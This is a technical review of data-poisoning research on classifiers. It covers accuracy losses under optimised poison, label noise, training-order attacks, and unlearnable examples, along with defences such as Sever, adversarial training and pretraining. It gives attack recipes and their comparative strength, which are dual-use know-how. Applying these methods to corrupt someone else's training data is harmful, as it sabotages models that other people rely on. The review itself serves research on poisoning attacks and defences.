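Suppose a test set contains 73 positives and 27 negatives. A model that correctly identifies 67 of the positives and 24 of the negatives has an accuracy of 91% and an MCC of 0.78. After poisoning, it correctly identifies 70 positives but only one negative. Its accuracy is still 71%, which might seem mediocre but usable, but its MCC is −0.01 because it now labels nearly everything positive. College followed this pattern. At poisoning ratios of 15% and above, it had lost 18.5 points of accuracy and its average MCC was close to zero.

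#### The plateau on Spambase

On Spambase, a 5% poisoning ratio lowered accuracy by 26.0 points, and quadrupling the ratio lowered it by less than one point more. But the loss on clean training data, which the attack was designed to increase, kept rising, from a total of about 908 to 998. Costa and colleagues explain that a predicted probability can get worse without crossing the 50% threshold that decides the model's answer, in which case accuracy stays the same.

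Averaged over the 1,380 emails in the clean training set, the loss was 0.66 at the 5% poisoning ratio and 0.72 at 20%. A model that gave every email a 50% probability of being spam would have a loss of 0.69. Measured by loss, the smallest dose had already made the model almost as uninformative as a coin toss, which helps explain why accuracy had little further to fall.

Logistic regression also limits how high this loss can go. Training can always set every weight to zero, which gives every example a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, so the average loss over clean and poisoned examples together can't exceed 0.69. Even if the poisoned examples had no loss, the average over the clean ones could be at most 0.69 × 1.05, or 0.73, at a 5% ratio. The attack had already raised the loss about nine-tenths of the way to that limit.

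Accuracy also has a rough floor, because about 61% of the emails in Spambase are legitimate and a model that calls nearly everything legitimate is still about 61% accurate. The average MCC was close to zero at ratios of 10% and above, which is consistent with such a model. To lower accuracy much further, the attacker would have to make the model systematically wrong, which is harder than making it uninformative.

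#### What these experiments leave out

The attacker sees all the clean training data and can use feature values that may be impossible in reality. The Biopsy features are whole-number scores from 1 to 10, but poisoned records could contain fractional scores. A poisoned email in Spambase could combine the highest recorded frequency of every word, although no real email could. Costa and colleagues removed some columns from the orange juice data to avoid the worst cases, such as a store number halfway between two stores. An attacker limited to realistic examples could do no better on the measure the attack optimises, and would probably do worse.

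Other choices also limited the attack. The poisoned examples had to be split evenly between the two labels, even if another split would have done more harm. The attack also targeted the loss rather than accuracy, and it may not have raised the loss as much as possible, so different poisoned examples might have lowered accuracy further.

The training sets were also small. On the glass data, with 64 training examples, a 5% dose meant three poisoned examples, and the drop of 1.5 points was smaller than its standard deviation of 1.9 points across the five splits. Larger datasets can be vulnerable too. The IMDB training set had 25,000 reviews, and Koh and colleagues raised the error by 17 points with a 3% ratio, or 750 poisoned reviews. A larger dataset requires the attacker to produce more poisoned examples to reach a given percentage, even if it doesn't make the model more robust to that percentage.

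### Why some datasets suffer more than others

To explain the differences, Suya and colleagues started with a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each example has a single feature, the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and the model has a fixed slope, so training can only move the boundary between the classes or swap which class is on which side. They proved that the best attack places all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. If the range is wide enough, the poison causes the model to swap the classes, and an error rate of 2% without poison becomes 98%; otherwise, it only shifts the boundary.

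Shifting the decision boundary lowers accuracy more when more examples lie near it. Suppose poisoning moves the boundary by one standard deviation. If the class averages are two standard deviations apart, the error rises from 15.9% to 26.1%. If they are six apart, it rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, because very few examples lie between the old and new boundaries. A dataset should therefore be more robust if its classes are far apart, each class is tightly grouped, and the attacker can't place examples far outside the clean data.

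To apply this to real data with many features, Suya and colleagues used the clean model's scores as the single dimension. They divided the gap between the two classes' average scores by the spread of scores within a class and, separately, by the full range of scores that permitted poisoned points could have. Their theory predicts less damage when both ratios are high. The table shows the results for an SVM with a 3% poison ratio and no filter, under the most damaging of several leading attacks.

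| Dataset | Clean error | Accuracy drop (points) | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

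Logistic regression gave drops within about 1.2 points of these. The leading attacks also performed similarly on most datasets, which suggests that the data mattered more than the choice among them. On Enron, the range of scores open to the attacker was about 100 times the gap between average spam and average legitimate mail, so a few poisoned emails could have a very large effect on the classifier.

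Clean accuracy predicted robustness poorly. For the last row of the table, Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, which cut the clean error to 0.2%, but the attack did slightly more damage than before. Adult had by far the highest clean error and lost only 3.2 points. Its clean model was right 78.5% of the time, so its accuracy had room to fall, unlike Smarket's.

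The two ratios separate the robust datasets from the very vulnerable ones, but they don't rank the datasets reliably. Adult has the highest value on both but lost more accuracy than the two most robust digit pairs. The seven rows are also not all independent, because three are pairs of digits from one collection and two are versions of Enron. For Adult, the ratios predicted the increase in error only when Suya and colleagues left out the examples that the clean model already misclassified. They did this for every dataset in the table, and it made little difference to the others.

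Suya and colleagues describe their result as a correlation, although they have some evidence that these properties cause the difference. When they gradually changed one property of the data for digits 1 and 7 and held the other fixed, the damage also changed gradually. They also trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from a series of neural networks. Features from better networks had higher ratios, and classifiers trained on them lost less accuracy to poisoning, with a correlation of −0.98 between each ratio and the damage. But when filtering raised Enron's second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, above the value for Dogfish, the classifier still lost 25.6 points of accuracy on Enron, more than three times the loss on Dogfish. The first ratio hardly changed, so the overlap between the classes may have kept the model vulnerable.

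Costa and colleagues, writing three years later, say their results establish no general rule linking a dataset's properties to its vulnerability. Their hypotheses about margins and sensitive weights resemble the properties in the 2023 study, but they did not calculate the 2023 ratios for their own datasets. They also suggest, again without testing it, that poison may gain influence from combinations of features that never occur in the clean data. Having many features isn't enough to make a dataset vulnerable. Banknote, with only four features, lost 13.2 points of accuracy at a 5% poisoning ratio, while Ionosphere, with 33, lost 2.7.

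In both studies, spam data was the most vulnerable at the lowest dose reported. Accuracy fell by about 32 points on Enron at a 3% poisoning ratio and by 26 points on Spambase at 5%. These figures don't show which dataset is more vulnerable, because the experiments used different features, limits on the poison and penalties on large weights. Costa and colleagues warn that even comparisons among their own eight datasets depend on scaling and on the penalty. They used the same penalty setting throughout, but because their training loss is a sum over examples, that setting restrains a model trained on 64 examples much more than one trained on 1,380.

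## Measured accuracy loss in neural networks

At a poison ratio of 3%, optimised poison has lowered the accuracy of neural networks by between less than 0.1 and almost 14 percentage points. Much of this range comes from differences between attacks rather than between networks. ResNet-18, for example, lost about 2 points to one method, 5.5 to another and 13.7 to a third. Wrong labels lower accuracy far less, even in very large numbers.

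### Random label errors

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to the MNIST digits for every clean one, and test accuracy stayed above 90%. Networks usually reach about 99% on these digits, so the noise lowered accuracy by at most about 9 points, although it made up 99% of the training set. Networks were also robust to label noise on CIFAR and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and to wrong labels that favoured easily confused classes.

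Random label errors largely average out because they push a network towards giving every label the same probability, without favouring any particular wrong one. For example, if 101 very similar images of a 3 include one with a clean label and 100 with labels drawn at random from the ten digits, about ten of the random labels will be "3" and about ten will name each of the other digits. The label "3" therefore appears about 11 times and each other digit about 10 times. The network gets the lowest average loss by giving "3" a probability of 10.9% and each other digit 9.9%. It then has almost no confidence in its answer, but the answer still counts as correct because accuracy only measures whether the most probable digit is the right one.

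These counts are averages, and chance can easily erase a lead of 11 to 10 in a small sample. For the correct label to lead a given incorrect label by two standard deviations, the network would need about 8,500 similar images, 84 of them clean. With only 10 random labels per clean one, it would need about 130 images, 12 of them clean. This is only a rough guide because real images differ from one another, but it fits Rolnick and colleagues' finding that a network needs a larger dataset as the correct labels become more diluted.

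"Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise" also describes noise as reducing the effective batch size. Networks usually train on small batches and adjust their parameters after each batch. At 100 random labels per clean one, a batch of 256 examples contains about two or three clean ones. The adjustments from the randomly labeled examples mostly cancel out, so the network learns roughly as it would from a much smaller clean batch.

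Errors average out only if they are spread over several wrong answers. If every wrong label on a 3 were "8", the network would learn to call 3s 8s once more than half of the labels on 3s were wrong. Consistent flipping is therefore more dangerous than random noise, but a small amount is still outweighed by the clean labels, which outnumber flipped ones by about 33 to 1 at a 3% ratio.

Recent figures for consistent flips are correspondingly small. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) used the rule from the 2022 experiments, which relabels class y as 10 − y, at a 3% dose. A fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, lost 0.05 points of accuracy on the digits, and a small convolutional network lost 0.17 points on CIFAR-10. Logistic regression lost more, at 1.52 points on the digits.

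### Optimised poison on one scale

Lu, Kamath and Yu's two studies allow a fairly direct comparison of optimised attacks. All the doses below are poison ratios, and the researchers retrained every model from scratch. In the 2023 study, they also started every retraining run from the same random seed, so differences between attacks don't come from different starting parameters.

The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points. TinyImageNet has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18. Other researchers designed gradient matching for targeted attacks. It looks for poisoned data that pushes the model's weights in the same direction as training the model to misclassify clean data would.

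| Data and model | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, 3% | Gradient matching, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 3% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 3.33 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.04% | 1.50 | 2.82 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 2.01 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 6.01 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
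| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 4.42 | 5.53 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

Gradient cancelling, which chooses a bad model first and then searches for poison that keeps training from moving away from it, did the most damage in every row. With 3% poison, ResNet-18's accuracy was 81.22%. The model still works as a ten-class classifier, but it makes nearly four times as many errors as the clean model. Even with as many poisoned images as clean ones, ResNet-18 classified 76.62% of test images correctly.

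The 2022 attack lowered accuracy much more than earlier methods did. Lu and colleagues (2022) compared it with MetaPoison, another method designed for targeted attacks, which lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.05 points. On the digit data, the older gradient method that needed about 90 days of computing lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.09 points. Running the full 2022 attack on ResNet-18 required too much computing, so the researchers divided the training data into eight parts and attacked each part separately.

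The damage from the 2022 attack to ResNet-18 varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points over three runs. The 2023 results have no error bars, but gradient cancelling differs from the other attacks by at least 3 points in every row at 3% poisoning, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gaps.

### A faster attack in 2026

The 2022 attack approximates the inverse of the network's stiffness matrix with an iterative method that improves its estimate with each pass but needs many passes when the matrix is ill-conditioned.

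Liao and colleagues replaced this step with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which treats each layer separately. KFAC stores two matrices per layer, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs has 614,656 weights, so its exact stiffness matrix has about 378 billion entries. KFAC's two matrices have 614,656 entries each, and the attacker can invert them separately.

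The new version was both faster and stronger at a 3% poison ratio. The drops and times below are averages over five runs.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Drop, 2022 attack | Drop, KFAC version | Hours, 2022 attack | Hours, KFAC version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.34% | 2.78 | 5.40 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.02% | 1.48 | 3.99 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
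| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 64.30% | 2.04 | 3.44 | 21.5 | 6.2 |

BOME, a method that avoids the stiffness matrix, took about as long as the KFAC version but did less damage, lowering accuracy by between 1.63 and 2.22 points. Speed alone therefore doesn't explain the KFAC version's advantage, and its better approximation of the matrix seems to matter.

These results are weak evidence of progress since 2023, because Liao and colleagues compared their attack with BOME, label flipping and the 2022 attack, but not with gradient cancelling. On the digits, gradient cancelling had already lowered the accuracy of the fully connected network by 6.10 points and of logistic regression by 22.97 points at the same dose. They also did not test their attack on a ResNet, so none of their figures is comparable with the 13.73-point loss from 2023.

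On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that their attack lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 4.29 points, about twice the 2.04 points that Liao and colleagues measured for the same attack. The clean accuracies were 69.44% and 64.30%, respectively, so the networks or their training must have differed. In the 2026 experiment, the KFAC version of the attack lowered accuracy by 3.44 points, clearly more than the original attack did in that experiment but less than Lu and colleagues first reported.

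### How conditions change the result

The main results for gradient cancelling on digit images assume that the attacker can use any pixel values, including impossible ones that a developer could easily clip. Lu and colleagues (2023) therefore also tested a version that keeps the pixel values of poisoned images within the range of the clean ones.

Both versions were then tested against Sever, a filter that uses each training example's gradient, which measures how the example would change the model's parameters. Sever finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the most extreme examples along it. The table shows how much accuracy still dropped on MNIST after this filtering, at a 3% poisoning rate.

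| Model | Any pixel values | Any values, with Sever | Valid values only | Valid values, with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Fully connected network | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |

(The first figure for logistic regression is 22.97 in the researchers' main results and 22.79 here, which looks like two digits swapped in one of the tables.)

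Clipping and Sever each removed a little under half of the damage to the convolutional network, but using both removed only slightly more than half. This makes sense if both defenses counter extreme images. Such images can shift the parameters a lot, which makes them effective as poison and easy for Sever to find. Once the attacker stops using them, Sever can detect less of the poison.

The filter removed exactly as many examples as the attacker had added, an advantage a real developer would lack, but the attacker did not try to evade Sever specifically. The filter helped less at larger doses. At a 10% ratio, it reduced the convolutional network's drop from 20.10 to 16.55 points when the attacker could use any pixel values. Two other defences did little at 3%. Removing the examples that appeared to have the most influence on the model reduced the drop by about 1 point, and training on randomly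 altered copies of the data reduced it by 0.16 points.

Lu and colleagues do not state whether the CIFAR-10 attack used valid images, but the MNIST figures they report alongside it are for attacks without clipping. The 13.73-point drop for ResNet-18 may therefore depend on images that could not exist as normal files. If clipping reduced the damage by the same proportion as it did for the two digit networks, the drop would be about 7 or 8 points. This is a guess based on different networks and simpler images, and the reduction could be much larger. In the 2024 experiments on frozen feature layers, requiring poisoned photographs to look normal removed more than 90% of gradient cancelling's effect.

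This also complicates the comparison with the 2022 attack, whose poisoned images look similar to clean ones. Part of the increase from 5.54 to 13.73 points may come from giving the attacker more freedom. That freedom can't explain all of the improvement on the digits, however, because gradient cancelling with valid pixel values still lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 5.87 points, compared with 1.11 for the 2022 attack. With Sever also in place, the loss was 4.36 points.

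In the 2022 study, Lu and colleagues tested two older attacks on images of the digits 1 and 7 at a constant poisoning ratio of 3% and found that both did less damage as the training set grew. One was the slow gradient method that barely affected the convolutional network on the full digit data. The original demonstration of that method used subsets of 1,000 training images. A large accuracy drop in a small experiment may therefore be smaller on a full dataset, even at the same poisoning ratio.

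Replacing clean images with poisoned ones lowered accuracy only slightly more than adding poisoned images to an intact training set. When Lu and colleagues (2023) replaced randomly chosen clean images, the convolutional network's accuracy loss rose from 9.55 to 9.62 percentage points and the fully connected network's from 6.10 to 6.35. An attacker who could choose which clean images to remove might cause a larger loss.

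### Harmful ordering and stalled training

Most networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, no gradient passes back through it, so it may never recover. Engineers call this a dying ReLU. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to cause it deliberately, first by changing only the order of the training data.

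In their ordering attack, the attacker chooses which examples a network trains on first. From a pool of 5,000 digit images, the attacker tries each unused image next in the sequence, runs the training updates, and keeps the image that leaves the lowest sum of weights in a chosen layer. Lower weights should make negative inputs more likely. The attacker then places this sequence before the rest of the 60,000 training images. The attack changes no images or labels, so it isn't data poisoning in the usual sense, but it requires similar access to the training process.

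The effect was small. After five passes through the data, accuracy was 95.93% with normal training and 95.04% when the attacker had arranged the first 100 images. Arranging 20 images lowered accuracy by 0.54 points and arranging 50 lowered it by only 0.26, so the loss did not grow steadily with the number of images arranged. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance, and the largest drop, 0.89 points, is not much bigger.

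Their poisoning attack had a much larger effect. The attacker first puts a local copy of the network into a bad state, either with the ordering attack or by rearranging its weights so that many units receive negative inputs. The attacker then creates synthetic images that would change the network in that state in much the same way as a whole class of real images. The method comes from privacy research, where an eavesdropper uses it to reconstruct someone's training images from shared gradients. Finally, the attacker adds 200 of these synthetic images, all labeled as the same digit, to the 60,000 real ones, for a poison ratio of 0.33%. The victim's network starts from its own initial parameters and trains on the data in shuffled order.

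After five passes, most of the poisoned networks had an accuracy of about 86% to 88%, compared with about 96% for clean training. With poison made from the ordering attack, nine of the ten label choices produced a drop of this size, and the tenth had almost no effect at any point. With poison made from rearranged weights, eight of the ten label choices produced such a drop.

Differences in training make it hard to tell whether the attack tested by Li and colleagues is more efficient than gradient cancelling. It lowered accuracy by about 9 points at a 0.33% dose, while gradient cancelling lowered a fully connected network's accuracy by 6.10 points with nine times as much poison. Lu and colleagues, who tested gradient cancelling in 2023, trained their networks until the parameters settled, while Li and colleagues stopped after five passes. Li and colleagues' clean network had reached only about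 96% accuracy, compared with 98.04% for Lu and colleagues' fully connected network.

Some of the poisoned networks were already recovering. One network's accuracy rose from about 86% or 87% to about 94% or 95% in the fifth pass. When Li and colleagues added poison for all ten digits at once, 2,000 images in total, accuracy started low but returned to nearly normal within the five passes. Ten times as much poison did less lasting damage, which fits better with the poison mainly delaying learning than with it permanently moving the point where training settles. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the other networks would have recovered with more training.

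The pattern also suggests that the network had not learned to recognise one digit. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so this would lower accuracy by about 10 points, which the network might regain suddenly. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which can't confirm this. They also didn't count inactive units or add 200 ordinary images with the same label as a control. The experiment shows that a few synthetic images can disrupt early training in a small network, but it doesn't establish that dying units are the reason.

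### Resistant networks or weak attacks?

Most of these experiments found modest drops in accuracy, which may mean that deep networks are hard to poison or that researchers have not found the best attacks.

The comparison with logistic regression supports the first reading. On the same digit images and at the same dose, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 22.97 points for logistic regression, 6.10 for the fully connected network and 9.55 for the convolutional network. In 2022, Lu and colleagues also found that the convolutional network was more robust than the fully connected one, and Liao and colleagues suggest that more complex models are less vulnerable. The pattern among networks is unreliable, though, because gradient cancelling did more damage to the convolutional network, the reverse of the 2022 result. The convolutional network in the 2026 study also trained on different images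 from the other two models, so its smaller drop may have little to do with its design.

Mathematical results also support the view that networks resist poisoning. Poisoned examples have a limited influence on training, so an attacker needs a minimum amount of them to produce any chosen bad model. In the convolutional digit network, gradient cancelling aimed for a model that would have been 24.78 points less accurate, which requires a poison ratio of at least about 25%. Lu and colleagues (2023) report a minimum of 98%, using a two-class formula that better predicted the attack's success, but with ten classes only the 25% minimum is guaranteed.

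That guarantee covers only one particular bad model and does not rule out others that are just as inaccurate and easier to reach. Gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 9.55 points at a 3% dose, which was far below the minimum needed to reach its target model. Training stopped short of the target but still produced a model less accurate than the clean one.

The evidence that the attacks are weak is more direct. The 2022 attack changed the fully connected network's parameters by 55% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.50 points. When Lu and colleagues (2023) overwrote the parameters directly, a 50% change lowered accuracy by 20.03 points. The 2022 attack therefore moved the parameters far enough to cause a much larger loss, but in a fairly harmless direction.

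A better choice of target also explains much of gradient cancelling's success. To test this, Lu and colleagues kept the method for computing poison the same but aimed it at milder targets, the poisoned models that the 2022 attack had produced with a 100% dose. Gradient cancelling then lost nearly all of its advantage. At a 3% dose, it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.98 points and the fully connected network's by 1.39, slightly less than the 2022 attack had.

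Some targets worked better than those used in the main experiments. When Lu and colleagues halved all the parameters of a target model, it kept the same accuracy but became less confident, so less poison was needed to keep the model at those parameters. At a 3% dose, this change increased the accuracy drop from 9.55 to 12.03 points for the convolutional network and from 6.10 to 9.29 points for the fully connected one. Similarly, in the 2026 results, a better approximation of one matrix was enough to more than double the 2022 attack's effect on the fully connected network.

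Neural networks seem to resist small doses of poisoned data better than logistic regression does on the digit data, but the very small accuracy drops reported before 2023 mostly reflected weak attacks. The later figures probably underestimate the worst case for an attacker who can set pixels to any value. There is much less evidence on attackers who must use valid images, and nearly all of it here comes from handwritten digits.

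Available guarantees put only a loose upper limit on the damage. Lu and colleagues (2023) tested a defence that divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. Each poisoned example can affect only one model, so when the vote is lopsided enough, no attack of a given size can change the result. With 3,000 models and a poison ratio of 0.8%, the guarantee held for about half of the digit test images for the convolutional network. The gradient cancelling attack lowered the defended system's accuracy by only 1.52 points, from 93.15% to 91.63%. The system's worst possible accuracy at that poison ratio could therefore be anywhere between about 50% and 92%. The defence itself also reduced accuracy, since the undefended network scored 96.36% under the same attack, higher than the defended system scored on clean data.

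## When every training example is altered

Adding 3% of optimised poison to the training data lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on small colour photographs by at most about 14 points. Altering every training image, each by too little for a person to notice, has lowered it by 88 points. Researchers call these images unlearnable examples, and most study the technique as a form of protection. The owner of the photographs alters them before publishing them, so that a developer who collects them without permission can't train a useful model on them.

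The labels stay correct, and the changes are small. Each colour value in a digital image runs from 0 to 255, and most studies allow a change of at most 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range.

### Two opposite recipes

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed what they call error-minimising noise. An ordinary attacker looks for data that raises the loss, but they looked for changes δ that lower it:

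choose w and δ to minimise L(x + δ, y; w), with every entry of δ between −8 and 8

They train a network for a few steps on the altered images, adjust each image's δ to reduce the network's loss, trim δ back to the limit, and repeat until the network makes almost no errors. They reasoned that an image with almost no loss barely changes the parameters, so a network has nothing to learn from it. The noise δ can be different for every image or the same for all images in a class.

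Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) did the reverse in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They trained a network on clean images, then altered each image until that network misclassified it, and kept the original label. The network might then classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, while the label still said "dog". In a class-targeted version, they altered all the images in one class towards the same wrong class.

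The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-18 after training on fully altered data. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

| Data | Alteration | Largest change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after altering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 8 | 94.56% | 90.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Error-minimising, one pattern per image | 8 | 94.77% | 19.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 8 | 94.95% | 16.42% |
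| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 8 | 94.56% | 6.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, class-targeted | 4 | 94.56% | 23.79% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, class-targeted | 8 | 66.56% | 1.45% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, class-targeted | 4 | 66.56% | 3.57% |

The two studies disagree about how well error-maximising noise works. Huang and colleagues also tested it on individual images and reported that it did not stop a network from learning, but Fowl and colleagues' version produced the largest accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 in the table. Fowl and colleagues adjusted each image 250 times rather than 20 and allowed for the random crops and flips that developers apply in training. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

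Error-minimising noise, the older method, still compares well with more elaborate ones. In 2026, Liao and colleagues compared it with methods that solve the attacker's two nested problems more directly. They computed all the alterations on a small convolutional network, then trained a ResNet-18 on the altered images. Error-minimising noise lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.36% to 32.71% and took less than half an hour to compute. The best of the nested methods, their own, lowered it to 42.33% and took 3.8 hours.

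### Why the network learns the pattern

A change of 8 in one pixel's colour value is invisible, but a network can add up thousands of such changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose each varies independently by about 60 from image to image, and a pattern shifts every value up or down by 8. A weighted sum whose signs match the pattern's gains about 24,600 from the pattern, while differences between images change it by only about 3,300. This is a rough estimate, since neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together. If the pattern is correlated with the label, a network can predict the label from it far more simply than from the shape of a bird.

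Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, measured how simple these patterns are. Using alterations from four attacks, they trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from its alteration alone. It fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the labels, while a linear classifier trained on the clean images fitted 49.9%.

The attacks might work for some other reason and produce simple patterns as a by-product. To test whether simplicity itself causes the damage, Yu and colleagues made patterns designed only to be simple. They picked a different corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class, scattered random points around it, turned each point into a grid of coloured patches, and added the faint result to an image of that class. Generating the patterns requires no neural network and doesn't use the images. On CIFAR-10, it took under three seconds, compared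 with about an hour for the 2021 attacks, and the patterns lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%.

An easily separable pattern is therefore enough to cause the collapse, as long as it survives ordinary training. When Yu and colleagues replaced the patches with pixel-by-pixel noise, accuracy stayed high under random cropping and flipping.

Once the network predicts the labels confidently from the pattern, the images barely affect its parameters. The layers that would have learned to recognise birds stop changing. Clean test images don't contain the pattern, so the network can't use it to classify them. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, observed this sequence during training. Networks learned from both the images and the patterns early on, but then the shallow layers settled on the patterns and passed unhelpful signals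 to the deeper ones.

The shortcut account in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* does not fully explain adversarial alterations. A network that had learned only an arbitrary pattern should do about as well as guessing, but an accuracy of 6.25% is worse than that. Fowl and colleagues found that their networks had learned specific wrong associations. If dogs had been altered towards cats, the trained network called clean cats dogs. The networks fitted 99.99% of the altered training images but classified only 6.16% of the same images correctly without the alterations. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each altered image with the class that the first network assigned to it, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) proposes another explanation based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

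### Removing the protection

The most effective early countermeasure was adversarial training. Before each training step, the developer changes every image, within a small limit, in whatever way most raises the network's loss, then trains on the result. These changes can cancel a faint pattern, so that it no longer reliably predicts the label, but they are too small to cancel the picture itself. With adversarial training, Fowl and colleagues reached 83.01% accuracy on data that otherwise left a ResNet-18 at 7.25%. Huang and colleagues reached about 79% on data altered with their own noise.

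Adversarial training requires much more computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Altering the data therefore still hinders a developer who takes it and has to use adversarial training.

The other six defences that Fowl and colleagues tried took less computation but restored less accuracy. The best of them, clipping the training gradients and adding noise to them, gave an accuracy of 24.61%. Error-minimising noise was easier to disrupt, and one of four ways of randomly altering the training images raised accuracy to 58.51%. Dang and colleagues designed a staged training schedule to keep networks from settling on the patterns, and report that it defeated every leading poisoning method of the time.

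#### Starting from a trained network

All of these results come from networks that start with random parameters. Developers often start instead with a network already trained on a large image collection and adjust it to their own data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that starting with a trained network is alone enough to defeat much of the protection. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and continued training all its layers on altered CIFAR-10 images. They also compressed the altered images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

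| Alteration | Random start | Pretrained | Pretrained, light JPEG (quality 90) | Pretrained, heavy JPEG (quality 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 84.10% | 82.64% | 73.95% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% | 68.22% | 74.46% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic patterns | 13.54% | 54.20% | 55.47% | 71.00% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% | 77.15% | 75.33% |
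| Game unlearnable examples | 13.25% | 23.17% | 60.94% | 72.88% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 15.91% | 68.08% |

Researchers designed robust error-minimising noise to withstand adversarial training, but it was among the weakest methods against a pretrained network. Game unlearnable examples come from a generator that approximates the solution of a Stackelberg game, according to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026). They still worked against the pretrained network, but light compression removed most of their effect.

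A pretrained network can already tell objects apart, so it can use the picture to predict the label from the start, and the pattern has less of an advantage. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as they replaced more layers.

Their own method, BAIT, makes a pattern strong enough to override the picture. They compute one pattern for each class. While a pretrained network trains on altered images with correct labels, they repeatedly put, for example, the "cat" pattern on pictures of other animals and adjust it until the network classifies them as cats. They start with the wrong class to which the network assigns the highest probability and end with the one to which it assigns the lowest. Using a pretrained network doesn't fully explain the improvement, because error-minimising noise recomputed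 on the same network still left an accuracy of 59.84%.

BAIT also has limits. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it lowered accuracy from 55.73% to 20.77%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. Error-minimising noise offered no protection there, with accuracy at 55.53%. BAIT withstood JPEG compression down to a quality of 20, where accuracy was 27.48%, but largely failed at 10. Compression that heavy visibly damages the images and lowers accuracy on clean data by about ten points. The clean baseline of 84.10% is also about ten points below what ResNet-18 reached from a random start in the 2021 studies, so a better-tuned pretrained network might resist BAIT more strongly.

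Current work covers other kinds of data and larger models. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists methods for music, medical images, graphs and text. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) addresses the unauthorised fine-tuning of large vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that such models may resist existing unlearnable examples because of their extensive training and greater capacity. That would fit the results for pretrained image networks. Some researchers now derive certified upper limits on the accuracy a model can reach on protected data, rather than relying on tests against known countermeasures.

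### When clean data remains

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) describe unlearnable examples as the extreme case of their theory of how much poison an attack needs, with a poison share of 100% and no clean data left to offset the poison. Huang and colleagues tested smaller shares by altering a random part of CIFAR-10 and leaving the rest clean.

With 80% of the images altered, accuracy was 86.85%, about 8 points lower than with fully clean data. A model trained on only the remaining clean fifth scored 84.30%, so adding the 40,000 altered images raised accuracy by 2.55 points. The 8-point loss therefore came from having fewer clean images, not from harm done by the altered ones. The table gives the same comparison for each share of altered images, using one pattern per image. Its last column shows how much the same images would have added without the alterations.

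| Share altered | Clean part alone | Clean and altered together | Gain from altered images (points) | Gain if left unaltered (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
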